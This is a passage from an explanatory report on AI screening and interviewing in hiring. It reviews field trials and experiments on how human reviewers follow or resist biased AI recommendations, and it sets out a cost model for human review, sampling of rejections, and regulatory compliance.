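Recruiters who had the report used it to choose finalists. Their finalists had CV scores 5.6 points lower out of 100, but were 25 percentage points more likely to be rated at least "Mid-level" in every skill. CVs were a poor guide to these skills. In the frontend trial, 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill on their CVs in which the AI rated them "Not Familiar". An independent developer reviewed 60 of the transcripts and agreed with the AI on 96% of the skills. In all seven disagreements, the AI had given the higher rating.

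The report is probably less useful for experienced applicants. Aka and colleagues used micro1's past records to predict who would pass a final interview. They measured how often a model ranked a random person who passed above a random person who failed, where 50% is no better than chance. Adding the AI's ratings raised this from 62% to 79% for junior applicants, but only from 78% to 86% for others. An experienced developer's CV already contains a good deal of information, so a long interview adds less.

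### Recruiters and AI scoring the same answers

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, compared human and AI judgement directly by having both judge the same applicants. These people applied for programming, web design and content jobs in the United States from April 2024. They recorded answers to five questions on a commercial interview platform that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies used at the time.

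The platform's AI scored 1,019 interviews from their transcripts alone. Its developers had trained it on more than 125,000 interviews that experts had rated. Four professional recruiters separately watched or listened to the same 1,019 interviews and scored them by the same criteria, without knowing that an AI was also scoring them. The AI's scores and the recruiters' scores had a correlation of 0.43, so the AI and the recruiters often disagreed about who was best.

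| Share of the shortlist | Recruiters' top 25% | AI's top 25% | AI's top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 62.9% | 48.1% | 42.2% |
| Underrepresented minorities | 30.3% | 37.4% | 42.0% |

The AI's shortlists would include more women and more minority applicants (mainly Black and Hispanic) than the recruiters' shortlists, but that doesn't make them fairer. About 59% of the people who completed an interview were men. If the rest were women, the AI's top 25% implies an impact ratio of about 0.64, with men at a disadvantage, and the recruiters' top 25% implies a ratio of about 0.85, with women at a disadvantage. Only the AI's shortlist would raise a warning under the four-fifths rule, unless its scores reflect real differences in ability.

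To compare the accuracy of the AI's and recruiters' scores, Avery and colleagues looked up applicants on LinkedIn about 12 months later, found roughly 80% of them, and checked who had a new job or role. An AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7.2 percentage point higher chance of having one, compared with 3.9 points for a recruiter's score. When the researchers put both scores into one model, the figure for the AI fell only slightly, to 6.8 points, while the figure for recruiters fell to 0.9 points.

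The AI's scores probably predicted these outcomes better than the recruiters' scores did, but by how much is uncertain. In a model with both scores, the gap between them is 5.8 points, with a standard error of 3.3 (confidence interval about −1 to 12). Neither score was a strong predictor. The AI's explained about 2% of the variation in who got a new job or role, and the recruiters' 0.6%. A separate automatic CV score added information that neither interview score contained.

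The recruiters' scores had several weaknesses. If an applicant answered the first question well, recruiters tended to score the other four highly too, with correlations above 0.8. The AI's correlations were around 0.5. Each extra question improved the AI's predictions, while the recruiters' predictions barely improved after the first. Nearly half of the recruiters' scores fell between 3 and 4 out of 5, and so many applicants tied that the same score was the cut-off for both the top 10% and the top 25%. Recruiters' scores also drifted upwards over the day and became less predictive.

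An employer can address some of this without AI. A recruiter could score everyone's answer to one question before starting the next, and stop after a few hours. The comparison is also slightly unfair to recruiters, because these four worked for an outside firm, had not conducted the interviews, and were not choosing a future colleague. A manager who knows the job and can ask follow-up questions might judge better.

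### Applicants who leave before anyone judges them

In the same study, Avery and colleagues measured how many applicants an interview puts off. They randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to groups before the interview stage and told all of them that they had passed the initial screening. In the comparison group, where people only had to click a link to say they were still interested, 85% continued. Of the 94 people invited to a live Zoom interview, 68% took part. Of those invited to a recorded interview, 40% completed it, about 53% lower than the comparison group's rate.

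Most of the drop in completion came from the recorded interview itself, and having a person score the answers would hardly have reduced it. The researchers told some applicants that AI would assess their recording and others that the hiring team would. Completion was only 3 percentage points lower in the group told about AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Asking for video instead of audio lowered completion by 6 points.

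Many strong applicants also left. Among those with CV scores in the top 10%, 92% of the comparison group continued, while only 44% of those asked to record an interview completed one. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, although women and men continued at similar rates when they only had to click a link. In a follow-up survey experiment, 606 people with relevant skills rated recorded interviews as less fair than live ones and assumed that the employer had invited more competitors.

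At micro1, 75% of the people invited to the AI interview dropped out. Experience, education, gender and CV score explained less than 1% of the variation in who left. Five months later, 21% of those who completed the interview and failed it reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who never completed it. People searching harder for work may have been more willing to spend 40 minutes on an interview.

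Applicants in the Philippines were much more willing to talk to an AI. When PSG let them choose, 78% picked the AI over a recruiter. Those who picked the AI had lower test scores on average than those who picked a recruiter. Everyone had to do an interview either way, and the AI could call sooner. Applicants seem to mind an AI interview less when it replaces a human one than when it adds work before anyone at the company has spoken to them.

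### Where people's judgement helped

| Study | What AI did | What people did | What the researchers randomised | Main measure | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awuah and colleagues | Scored written answers | Scored answers in three groups; interviewed and hired in all four | Evaluator alone, evaluator with advice, or AI alone | Later hiring success | GPT-4 with the researchers' instructions |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Conducted interviews | Decided on every offer | Human interviewer, AI interviewer or choice | Offers, job starts, one-month retention | Voice agent already in use at PSG |
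| Aka and colleagues | Interviewed applicants and rated skills | Chose the shortlist and held the final interview | AI interview or none; report or none | Passing the final interview | micro1's own interviewer |
| Avery and colleagues | Scored recorded answers | Scored the same answers separately | Recorded interview, live interview or neither | Continuing; new jobs a year later | Commercial interview platform |

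Only the Ghana trial compared assisted screening with full automation, so the case for removing the human evaluator rests on one organisation, one kind of job and a model from 2023. The American interviews also support removal, because a recruiter's score for an answer added little to the prediction once the AI had scored that answer. In both studies, the person and the AI worked from essentially the same material, though recruiters could also hear or see the applicant.

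Decision support did better at micro1. Recruiters there learned whether an applicant could do what the CV claimed, which they couldn't have found out otherwise. They also saw the report before they chose the shortlist, so they had less reason to defend an earlier opinion. Either difference could explain why recruiters at micro1 used the AI's output and evaluators in Ghana didn't. A trial that varied the order and the information separately could show which matters more.

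People also contributed by gathering their own evidence later in the process. Assessors in Ghana met the applicants whom GPT-4 had passed, and micro1's hiring managers tested the finalists without seeing the AI's report. PSG's recruiters checked the AI's interviews against a separate test. This suggests that the retailer with 700 applications to score may gain more from an hour spent on a well-designed interview or work sample than from an hour spent rescoring CVs after the AI.

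None of the four studies tested the check that matters most under the law, in which a person reviews the applicants an AI has rejected. Recruiters in the frontend trial could have shortlisted people who hadn't completed the AI interview, but they concentrated on the 287 who had completed it and met the platform's pass mark, much as the manager in the ICO's example concentrates on green applicants. An employer could test that check by having someone review a random half of its AI's rejections and sending the applicants they reinstate to an interviewer who doesn't know how those applicants were selected.

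Having a manager review AI rejections may be worthwhile even if it overturns few of them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes two studies in which adding this review improved applicants' reactions to the organisation. Those reactions aren't evidence that the review corrects mistakes.

### Why a successful interview may not mean a good hire

Most of these results depend on another person's opinion. At micro1, success meant passing a hiring manager's interview, and in Ghana it depended on an assessment centre. Interviewers can be wrong, and they may reward the same things the AI does. Someone who speaks confidently could do well with both an AI interviewer and a hiring manager without being a better programmer.

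Suppose the retailer's AI picks 40 people for a live interview and 20 pass, while the recruiters pick another 40 and 14 pass. If 10 people in each group would have done the job well, the AI was better than the recruiters at finding people who interview well, but no better at finding people who would do the job well.

This bias could also favour human screening, since human evaluators and interviewers may like the same kinds of applicant. GPT-4 performed better than human screening in Ghana despite any such advantage.

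The Ghana result is also harder to interpret because applicants from all four groups competed for the same limited number of fellowships. When someone from GPT-4's group got one, someone from another group may have missed out. If Lead for Ghana let GPT-4 screen everyone, it would fill the same number of places, perhaps with better people, rather than hire 73% more teachers. The 11-point gain doesn't show how much better those people would teach.

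PSG's records also cover what happened after the job offer. But one month is a short time to measure retention, even in call centres, and people can stay in a job without being good at it. Only some of the hires had performance records. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* reports that the three performance measures covered different sets of workers and months, and that none showed a significant difference. A large fall in quality is therefore unlikely among the workers measured, but the results don't show that AI interviews found better staff.

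LinkedIn profiles have the advantage of recording results that the employer running the trial didn't produce. But they mostly reflect other employers' hiring decisions, and some of those employers may have used the same or a similar interview platform. If so, the AI's score could partly predict who gets past AI screening. Counting a new job or role as success also treats a valued employee who stays in the same role as a failure.

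A better measure would be how well hires do the job after six months or a year, as judged by a supervisor who doesn't know how the company screened them. Few employers hire enough people to use it. If 60% of hires do well under the old method and 70% would under the new one, an employer would need about 356 hires from each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 10 hires per vacancy, the retailer would have to fill 72 vacancies to hire that many.

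## Experiments on people who review AI recommendations

Researchers can test reviewers directly by building a known bias or error rate into the AI's recommendations and checking whether the reviewers correct for it. In the three main experiments on hiring, reviewers often did not. Some closely followed a biased AI's recommendations, while others ignored advice that was better than their own judgement.

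Review only helps if it corrects more mistakes than it introduces. Suppose the retailer's AI is right about 600 of its 700 applicants. A recruiter who catches half of the 100 mistakes fixes 50 decisions. If the recruiter also overturns a tenth of the correct recommendations, that adds 60 mistakes, and the retailer would have done better without the review. It is harder for review to improve on a more accurate AI, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and more correct recommendations to overturn.

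### A fair AI and a discriminatory one

Between June and August 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested 706 HR staff and 705 bankers in Italy and Germany who make such decisions for a living (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

The applicants were 528 real members of the public in the two countries. In February 2023, they spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and played a game in which they received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The HR staff later "hired" people for the adding task, and the bankers "lent" to people in the loan game. Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and score on a questionnaire about motivation and confidence, which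 the researchers called an interview. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose did well.

The researchers randomly assigned each professional to work with no AI, a "fair" AI or a "generic" one. Both AIs graded the applicants, overall and on individual characteristics. The generic AI used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The fair AI used neither. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

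Participants gave little weight to either AI. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

| Average result of the applicants | Hiring (correct sums) | Lending (points repaid) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen without AI | 59.1 | 109.1 |
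| Chosen with the generic AI | 59.9 | 109.8 |
| Recommended by the generic AI | 64.8 | 119.8 |
| Chosen with the fair AI | 59.9 | 107.2 |
| Recommended by the fair AI | 61.2 | 114.9 |

Without AI, neither group chose significantly better than chance. Seeing an AI's recommendations did not improve their choices, although always following the generic AI would have led them to choose applicants who solved about five more sums on average. HR staff lost much less by ignoring the fair AI, because its picks solved an average of 61.2 sums, compared with 61 for all applicants.

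These figures probably make both AIs look better than they are, because the researchers trained them on the same 528 people whom the professionals later judged and did not test them on anyone new. The incentive to follow the advice was also small, since five more sums would have earned an HR participant about 85 cents.

### Gender and nationality

Without AI, participants chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. They also favoured Germans, though less clearly. Both tendencies seem to come from the hiring half of the experiment, since the bankers did not favour either gender or nationality. The gender result differed from what HR staff had said before the choices began, when they tended to state a preference for men.

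Results for each AI's effect on discrimination are available only for hiring and lending combined. With the fair AI, the advantage for women disappeared. The team's conference paper, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the advantage became a disadvantage with the generic AI. One chapter of the full report describes this change only as less discrimination against men. The two accounts may differ because of averaging, since the generic AI reversed the preference among male participants but had a weaker effect on female participants.

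The generic AI made participants less likely to choose Italians. The full report is inconsistent about whether it influenced Germans or Italians more. German participants who used the fair AI still favoured Germans, so it did not undo their existing bias. The generic AI's nationality grades influenced participants more than its gender grades did, even though the AI gave gender far more weight.

The researchers had also worried that a reviewer who discriminates might use a fair AI's grades as a baseline and adjust them to suit their own preferences. They found that people's preferences mattered about as much with either AI as without one.

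Participants who mostly ignored the generic AI still let through some of its bias and gained none of its accuracy. An employer could easily miss this and find the 55% figure reassuring, because it suggests that people think for themselves.

### Choosing CVs with a racially biased AI

People followed the AI much more closely in an American experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers analyzed answers from 528 US residents recruited through Prolific, a website where people do paid studies. Participants received $8.65 for about 25 minutes. They were not professional recruiters, and when asked about their experience hiring or managing staff, they most often said they had a little.

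In each of four rounds, participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two CVs belonged to White men and two to men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). ChatGPT had written the work histories for these four, which separate reviewers had rated as similar in quality. Names and memberships in student or cultural groups indicated race. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the AI never recommended him.

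The first round had no AI. In the other three, the researchers scripted the recommendations to be neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. They based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked CVs. In the severe version, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Some participants saw bias that matched common American stereotypes about race and status, and others saw the reverse.

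Participants had to pick three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate picked two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often the White candidates were in the majority.

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
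| Moderately favour White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severely favour White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severely favour the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

The widely quoted 90% figure comes from tests of severe bias in high-status jobs, such as sales engineer or nurse practitioner. About 90% of those shortlists contained both candidates from the favoured group and one from the other. The figure isn't the share of chosen people who came from the favoured group, or the share of all AI recommendations that participants accepted.

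The effect on candidates is still large. If 90% of shortlists have two White candidates and 10% have one, a White candidate has a 95% chance of an interview, compared with 55% for an equally qualified candidate from the other group. The impact ratio is 0.58, far below the 0.8 warning level. If reviewers had copied the AI completely, the ratio would have been 0.5, so their review barely reduced the bias.

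When the AI was moderately biased, which is closer to the bias of real models, people's choices matched the AI's almost exactly. Wilson and colleagues found no significant difference between people's rates and the AI's.

Some features of the design made it easy to follow the AI. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could use the recommendation to break the tie. Participants were not paid more for choosing well. Some were also careless, and the researchers discarded 15% of the rounds because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate. A recruiter who knows the job and sees real differences between applicants might resist the AI more. But many vacancies attract several people of similar quality, and a biased tool could do the most damage there because no single choice looks wrong.

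Participants who called the AI's advice unimportant could still be strongly influenced by it. Their choices changed by an average of 4 percentage points when severe bias in the advice matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them. They may have recognised the familiar kind of bias and missed the other. This analysis was exploratory, and participants gave their opinions after making their choices.

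### A better AI and a lazier reviewer

An older experiment tested whether people check an AI's recommendations less when the AI is better. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* begins with a mathematical model of a reviewer who can either accept the AI's assessment of an applicant or make an effort and find out the truth.

In the model, an applicant is either suitable or unsuitable, and p is the share who are suitable. The AI gives each applicant a signal s between 0 and 1. Suitable applicants tend to get high signals and unsuitable ones low signals, and a number called a sets how sharply the two differ. At a = 1 the signal is useless, and as a grows it becomes perfect. After seeing the signal, the reviewer works out the chance that the applicant is suitable:

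P(suitable | s) = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

Checking always reveals the right answer but lowers the reviewer's utility by C, where a correct decision is worth 1. The reviewer therefore checks only when the chance is between C and 1 − C. Outside that range, the AI's recommendation seems certain enough for the reviewer to follow it.

Suppose half of the retailer's 700 applicants are suitable and checking costs 0.1. An AI with a = 2 would be right 75% of the time alone. The recruiter checks every applicant whose signal is between 0.1 and 0.9, which is 80% of them, and mistakes remain for 1% of applicants, or 7 people. An AI with a = 3 would be right 87.5% of the time alone, but because its signals are more convincing, the recruiter checks only 41% of applicants and mistakes rise to 1.6%, or 11 people.

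In this example, the better AI leads to slightly worse decisions but saves the recruiter about 276 checks, a tradeoff a retailer might gladly accept. The model also assumes that a reviewer who makes an effort is never wrong, which the Joint Research Centre's results make hard to believe. If such reviewers do make mistakes, less checking does less harm than in the model.

### What happened when recruiters got the better AI

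To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters from an online freelance platform, each with at least a year's experience. For each of 44 applications for a software job, they decided whether the applicant's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

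The recruiters worked alone or with an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or over 99% of the time. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. Software engineers had built the two less accurate AIs for an earlier study. The first 12 applications were for practice, and the recruiters got feedback after each. The results below cover the other 32 applications and only the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

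| AI's accuracy | Share of advice followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Accuracy score out of 10, with confidence | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, which is strong evidence that they paid more attention. But they did not open significantly more sections of the application.

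The evidence that they made better decisions is weaker. The two groups' accuracy differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker AI did better only on a score that also rewarded confidence in correct answers, and that result was borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06). Citing the experiment as proof that worse AI leads to better hiring therefore overstates the findings.

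Inattention also can't be the whole explanation. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the 85% accurate AI would have been right 85% of the time. These recruiters were right 74% of the time, so their overrides must have introduced more errors than they corrected. They even rejected about 15% of the advice from an AI that they knew was almost never wrong. The recruiters seem to have trusted themselves enough to overrule the AI without checking carefully enough to find its mistakes.

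Recruiters with considerable HR experience gained more from the 75% AI than less experienced ones did, but gained less from the near-perfect one. The near-perfect AI still led to the best decisions of all, so these results are not a good reason to replace a good AI with a weaker one. Dell'Acqua suggests designing tools that keep reviewers engaged, and thinks stronger incentives might also help.

A later experiment by the Joint Research Centre is loosely comparable. Its generic hiring AI picked better workers than its fair one, but HR staff chose equally well with either. The staff did not learn how accurate each AI was, so the experiment doesn't retest the theory.

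### Why some reviewers follow and others don't

Workload probably explains part of the difference. Wilson and colleagues gave people four minutes to review five CVs, to imitate the pressure on real recruiters. The Joint Research Centre's participants compared two people on six short facts, which takes little effort even without AI. Wilson and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people over-relied on AI less often when the task was easy.

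Reviewers also respond to how good the AI appears. Dell'Acqua's recruiters followed more of the advice when they knew it was more accurate. However, people may start with a lower opinion of AI than of other people. Kaya and Bogers describe a study by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI. In the Ghanaian trial, evaluators disregarded GPT-4 because they doubted that it could recognise a good teacher.

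Reviewers' own preferences affect how far they follow AI recommendations. The professionals in Italy and Germany could see an applicant's age, education and nationality, and many had firm views about these. The Americans were choosing among CVs of nearly equal quality and, without AI, did not clearly favour either race, so they had little preference of their own to weigh against the AI's recommendations. This difference may be the main reason that the AI barely changed the professionals' choices, while the Americans followed it almost completely.

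A reviewer who has to answer for a decision might check the AI more carefully or only try to look independent. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) examines the second possibility. Workers sorted images, saw advice from an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could then change their answers. The experiment varied what an HR specialist would know when judging their work. Recruiters could feel the same pressure to look independent if their employer tracks overrides. If they think agreeing with the AI makes them look replaceable, they may overrule it when it is right.

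Employers' expectations can also work against fairness. In interviews with 13 participants after the European experiment, people said they represented their employer's view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A reviewer who thinks this way has little reason to reject a biased recommendation that fits what the company usually does.

### What a reviewer needs

The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, calls oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. This standard is harder to meet than most legal tests, which depend on whether the reviewer could have changed the decision. The HR staff in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had full power to override the AI and did so constantly, but their choices were no better than chance.

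Participants lacked the knowledge to choose well. Nobody can reliably tell from a stranger's age and income how fast they add numbers, and participants got no feedback that might have taught them. Some real screening may not be much better informed. In *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions* (Abril, Rangel and Zanoni, 2025), 277 recruiters in Ecuador chose between pairs of applicants without AI advice. As a group, their choices resembled random selection much more than they resembled an AI's choices. This is partly because the researchers had matched the applicants on experience and education, and the result doesn't show which applicants would have done the job better. Still, an employer should find out how well its recruiters choose unaided before relying on them to correct an AI tool.

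Reviewers also need information that the AI didn't use in its score. The professionals in the European experiment saw the same six facts that the AI used, so they couldn't tell when it had missed something. In the interviews, they said their advantage was in judging a person's particular circumstances, which the experiment didn't let them do. The recruiters at Jobindex, by contrast, could search the whole CV database.

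Gaube and colleagues add motivation and organisation to these requirements. Someone must assign the task explicitly, train the person and set aside the time. They also distinguish three levels of success. The easiest is for a person to take over when the AI reaches its limits, a harder one is for the person to spot its errors, and the hardest is for the person and the AI together to do better than either alone. An employer that only wants someone to handle applications the software can't read needs much less from its reviewers than one that expects them to find bias.

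Reviewers need time to make better decisions, but more time doesn't guarantee them. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent 50% more time on each application than those working alone, and got about 3 more decisions right in every 100.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Warning people that an AI discriminates is easy, but it did not work in the European experiment. Participants with the generic AI followed it as often as others followed the fair one, and rated it equally fair. Many had probably stopped thinking about the warning by the time they chose.

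Removing gender and nationality from the AI's data worked better, at least for gender. But the applicants it recommended then solved 61.2 sums on average, down from 64.8, and German participants remained biased against Italians. This change corrects only the AI, and a real CV contains many other clues to gender and nationality.

Wilson and colleagues tested an exercise that many employers use in bias training. Participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly they link racial groups with high or low status, either before or after choosing candidates. Taking the test first moved choices away from stereotypes by about 13 percentage points. For high-status jobs, for example, preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0 points and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is a promising trend, not an established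 effect. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices, which suggests that any benefit came from the reminder about bias. The researchers did not measure whether it would last until the next day.

Noticing an AI's bias may help reviewers more than a general reminder. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which an AI favoured German or Turkish candidates. People relied on the AI less once they noticed its bias.

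Explanations have helped reviewers in some experiments but not in others. The European participants saw a grade for each characteristic but did not make better choices. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a benefit from explanations about fairness, but in parole decisions. Parole files and job applications differ in many ways, so an employer would need to test whether such explanations help its own recruiters.

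Many people recommend having recruiters judge an applicant before they see the AI's score, but the effect on hiring decisions is uncertain. The Joint Research Centre, Wilson and colleagues, and Dell'Acqua showed the advice alongside the application, while the evaluators in Ghana always saw it afterwards. None of these studies compared the two orders. Judging first would probably make recruiters less likely to copy the AI in a case like Wilson's, where people had no strong opinion of their own, but it could also make them resist good advice.

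The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This seems sensible, since people in the experiment were poor judges of their own behaviour. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed it.

An employer can collect such data by testing its reviewers with cases where it knows the answer. The retailer could take 40 past applications from people whose work it has since seen, give half of them a misleading score, and mix them into a practice batch. It would then count how many misleading scores each recruiter corrected and how many accurate ones they overturned. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends comparing people who work alone, people who see only a prediction, and people who see a prediction with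 evidence. It also recommends recording how long they take to decide and how serious their errors are. If the retailer randomly assigned recruiters to these groups and had some judge applications before seeing the score, it would also learn which order works better for its own jobs.

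## What human review costs and when it pays

Human review takes paid time, and the experiments on reviewers show that it can make a hiring decision better or worse. An employer can therefore calculate the value of reviewing an application as the chance that the review corrects an error times the gain from correcting it, minus the chance that it introduces an error times the resulting loss, minus the cost of the reviewer's time.

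### The value of one look

In symbols, the value of a look at one applicant is

V = (e × c × G) − ((1 − e) × w × L) − k

| Term | Meaning | How an employer can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| e | Chance that the AI is wrong about the applicant | Have people assess a random sample without seeing the AI's output |
| c | Chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong recommendation | Plant known errors in a practice batch |
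| w | Chance that the reviewer overturns a correct one | Use the same practice batch |
| G | Gain from correcting an error | Estimate roughly from output and retention |
| L | Loss from introducing an error | Add up wasted interviews; estimate the value of lost applicants |
| k | Cost of the look | Multiply time by pay |

Few employers know e. In the 2021 survey of executives that Wang and colleagues cite, 88% agreed that qualified people are screened out because their CVs don't match the job description exactly. This suggests that the errors are common, but the survey didn't measure how often they happen.

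A reviewer's accuracy depends partly on how much the application reveals about the applicant. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) finds that AI helps weaker writers tailor their cover letters, so employers learn less from the letters about who wrote them. A reviewer who spends six minutes on a cover letter probably corrects fewer errors now than before ChatGPT.

G is the hardest term to estimate because it depends on who else applied. An employer that can't fill a job gains a lot from finding one more suitable candidate, while one with 10 jobs and 70 suitable candidates gains little unless the new candidate is better than someone it would have hired.

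### An invented example with 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 10 jobs, and the AI advances 100 and rejects 900. If a review takes six minutes and the reviewer costs $40 an hour, each review costs $4. These figures are invented, but the hourly cost is plausible. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, values a manager's hour at £35, including non-wage costs.

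Reviewing everyone costs $4,000, and reviewing only the top 100 costs $400. Suppose also that 50 of the 900 applicants the AI rejected were suitable, and 30 of the 100 it advanced were not. The reviewer corrects half of the AI's mistakes and overturns 5% of its correct recommendations. Each interview costs $60.

If the reviewer reads all 900 rejections, they reinstate 25 suitable people and about 42 unsuitable ones. The reading costs $3,600, and interviewing the unsuitable people costs about $2,550. That comes to about $246 for each suitable person found, so the review pays only if finding one is worth more than that.

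Among the top 100 applicants, the reviewer removes 15 unsuitable people, which saves $900 in interviews. The review costs $400, and the reviewer also removes three or four suitable people by mistake. The review saves money overall only if losing each suitable applicant costs the employer less than about $143.

When suitable people are scarce, this employer should review the applicants the AI rejected and rely on interviews to screen out weak candidates it advanced. Recruiters who concentrate on the top of the list instead review the advanced candidates and neglect the rejected ones.

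### Checking a random sample of rejections

The employer can check a random 100 of the 900 rejections, for another $400, to learn whether the rest are worth reading. Together with reviewing the top 100, this costs $800, a fifth of the cost of reading everything.

If 50 of the 900 were suitable, the sample should contain about 5.6 of them, and the chance that it contains none is about 0.2%. If only 10 were suitable, it should contain about 1.1, and the chance of none is about 31%. Finding no suitable applicants in the sample is therefore strong evidence against 50 missed applicants but weak evidence against 10. It rules out more than about 25 missed applicants with 95% confidence.

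The employer could decide in advance to read the other 800 rejections if the sample contains at least three suitable people. This rule would trigger a full review 93% of the time if 50 of the 900 rejected applicants were suitable, but only 9% of the time if 10 were.

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every suitable applicant. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding none of the 50 rises from 0.2% to about 5%. The reviewer should therefore spend longer on the sample than on ordinary applications. They also shouldn't know that the AI rejected these people, which the employer can hide by mixing in some applicants the AI advanced. The sample has to be random, because if the reviewer checks only people who narrowly missed the threshold, the employer learns nothing about the rest.

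### How volume, value and accuracy change the answer

The table shows what the employer gains or loses by reading all 900 rejections, of which 50 are mistakes. The value of finding one additional suitable applicant differs by column.

| Reviewer | Worth $100 | Worth $250 | Worth $500 | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects 80% of errors, overturns 2% of correct rejections | −$620 | +$5,380 | +$15,380 | $116 |
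| Corrects 50%, overturns 5% | −$3,650 | +$100 | +$6,350 | $246 |
| Corrects 30%, overturns 10% | −$7,200 | −$4,950 | −$1,200 | $580 |

Training reviewers can matter more than what they are paid. Even if the least accurate reviewer worked for free, the employer would spend $5,100 on wasted interviews to find 15 suitable people, or $340 per person found.

Human review is harder to justify when the AI is more accurate. If only 10 of the 900 rejections were mistakes, the reviewer in the middle row would find five of them, at about $1,254 each. But the employer would need to check a sample or run some other test to know that its AI was this accurate.

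Large employers have the strongest case for checking a random sample of rejections. An employer with 30 applicants for a specialist job can read every application for $120. It may struggle to find even one suitable person, so it has little reason to automate. With 100,000 applicants for similar jobs, reading everything costs $400,000, and the employer probably has more suitable candidates than it needs. Checking 100 random rejections still costs $400 and is nearly as informative as when there were only 900 rejections to sample from.

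### What compliance costs

Regulators have published a few cost estimates, but none covers compliance for a typical hiring tool. The ICO's most precise figure is £111 per organisation, the cost of a manager spending 3 hours and 10 minutes reading the ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions once. The ICO describes this as a conservative lower bound, since several teams at a large company would need to read the guidance.

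The ICO lists the larger costs, including risk assessments, changes to contracts, checks on suppliers, fairness testing, record-keeping and handling requests from applicants, but doesn't estimate how much they come to. It attributes most of them to the law, not to its guidance. It also cites a government estimate that the new law will save businesses £4.7 million a year in legal advice on AI. Spread across the 44,000 UK businesses that the ICO thinks use automated decisions, that is about £107 each a year.

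The California Privacy Protection Agency estimates that 5,233 firms will have to follow its rules on automated decisions, at a total cost of $447.7 million over ten years, or about $8,600 per firm per year. The estimate covers every kind of significant decision, so hiring alone may cost less. It is also rough, because the agency used its own "knowledge and expertise" to assume that the rules would apply to 10% of the businesses under the state's privacy law. Risk assessments, which the agency counts separately, add $621 million across all the firms that need them.

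The agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates a typical business's ongoing costs at $20,431 a year. That figure is a poor guide to what a hiring tool would add because it covers the whole package of rules, including cybersecurity audits, which account for 71% of the total cost.

An earlier draft of the California rules would have cost far more. According to CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, the agency had estimated that notices and opt-outs would cost $0.8 billion in the first year. CalChamber argued that this was too low because it counted staff pay and contractors but not how businesses and consumers would respond to the rules. The agency later limited the rules to tools that replace or substantially replace human decisions, which greatly reduced the number of firms affected. The agency's estimate for the 5,233 firms wouldn't include what other employers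 pay reviewers to stay outside the rules.

The agency also dropped a requirement that employers evaluate a tool before using the hiring exception to the opt-out. Employers can save money by skipping the evaluation, but then they won't know whether their tools meet the conditions for the exception.

Appeals usually cost less than reviewing every rejection. Suppose each appeal in the invented example takes 30 minutes, or $20. If 5% of the 900 rejected applicants appeal, the employer spends $900, while reading all 900 rejections would cost $3,600. Appeals cost more only if over 20% of those applicants appeal. The employer must also have trained reviewers available when appeals arrive, particularly in Colorado, where it has 45 days to finish each one. But appeals reveal mistakes only among people who complain, so they can't replace a random check.

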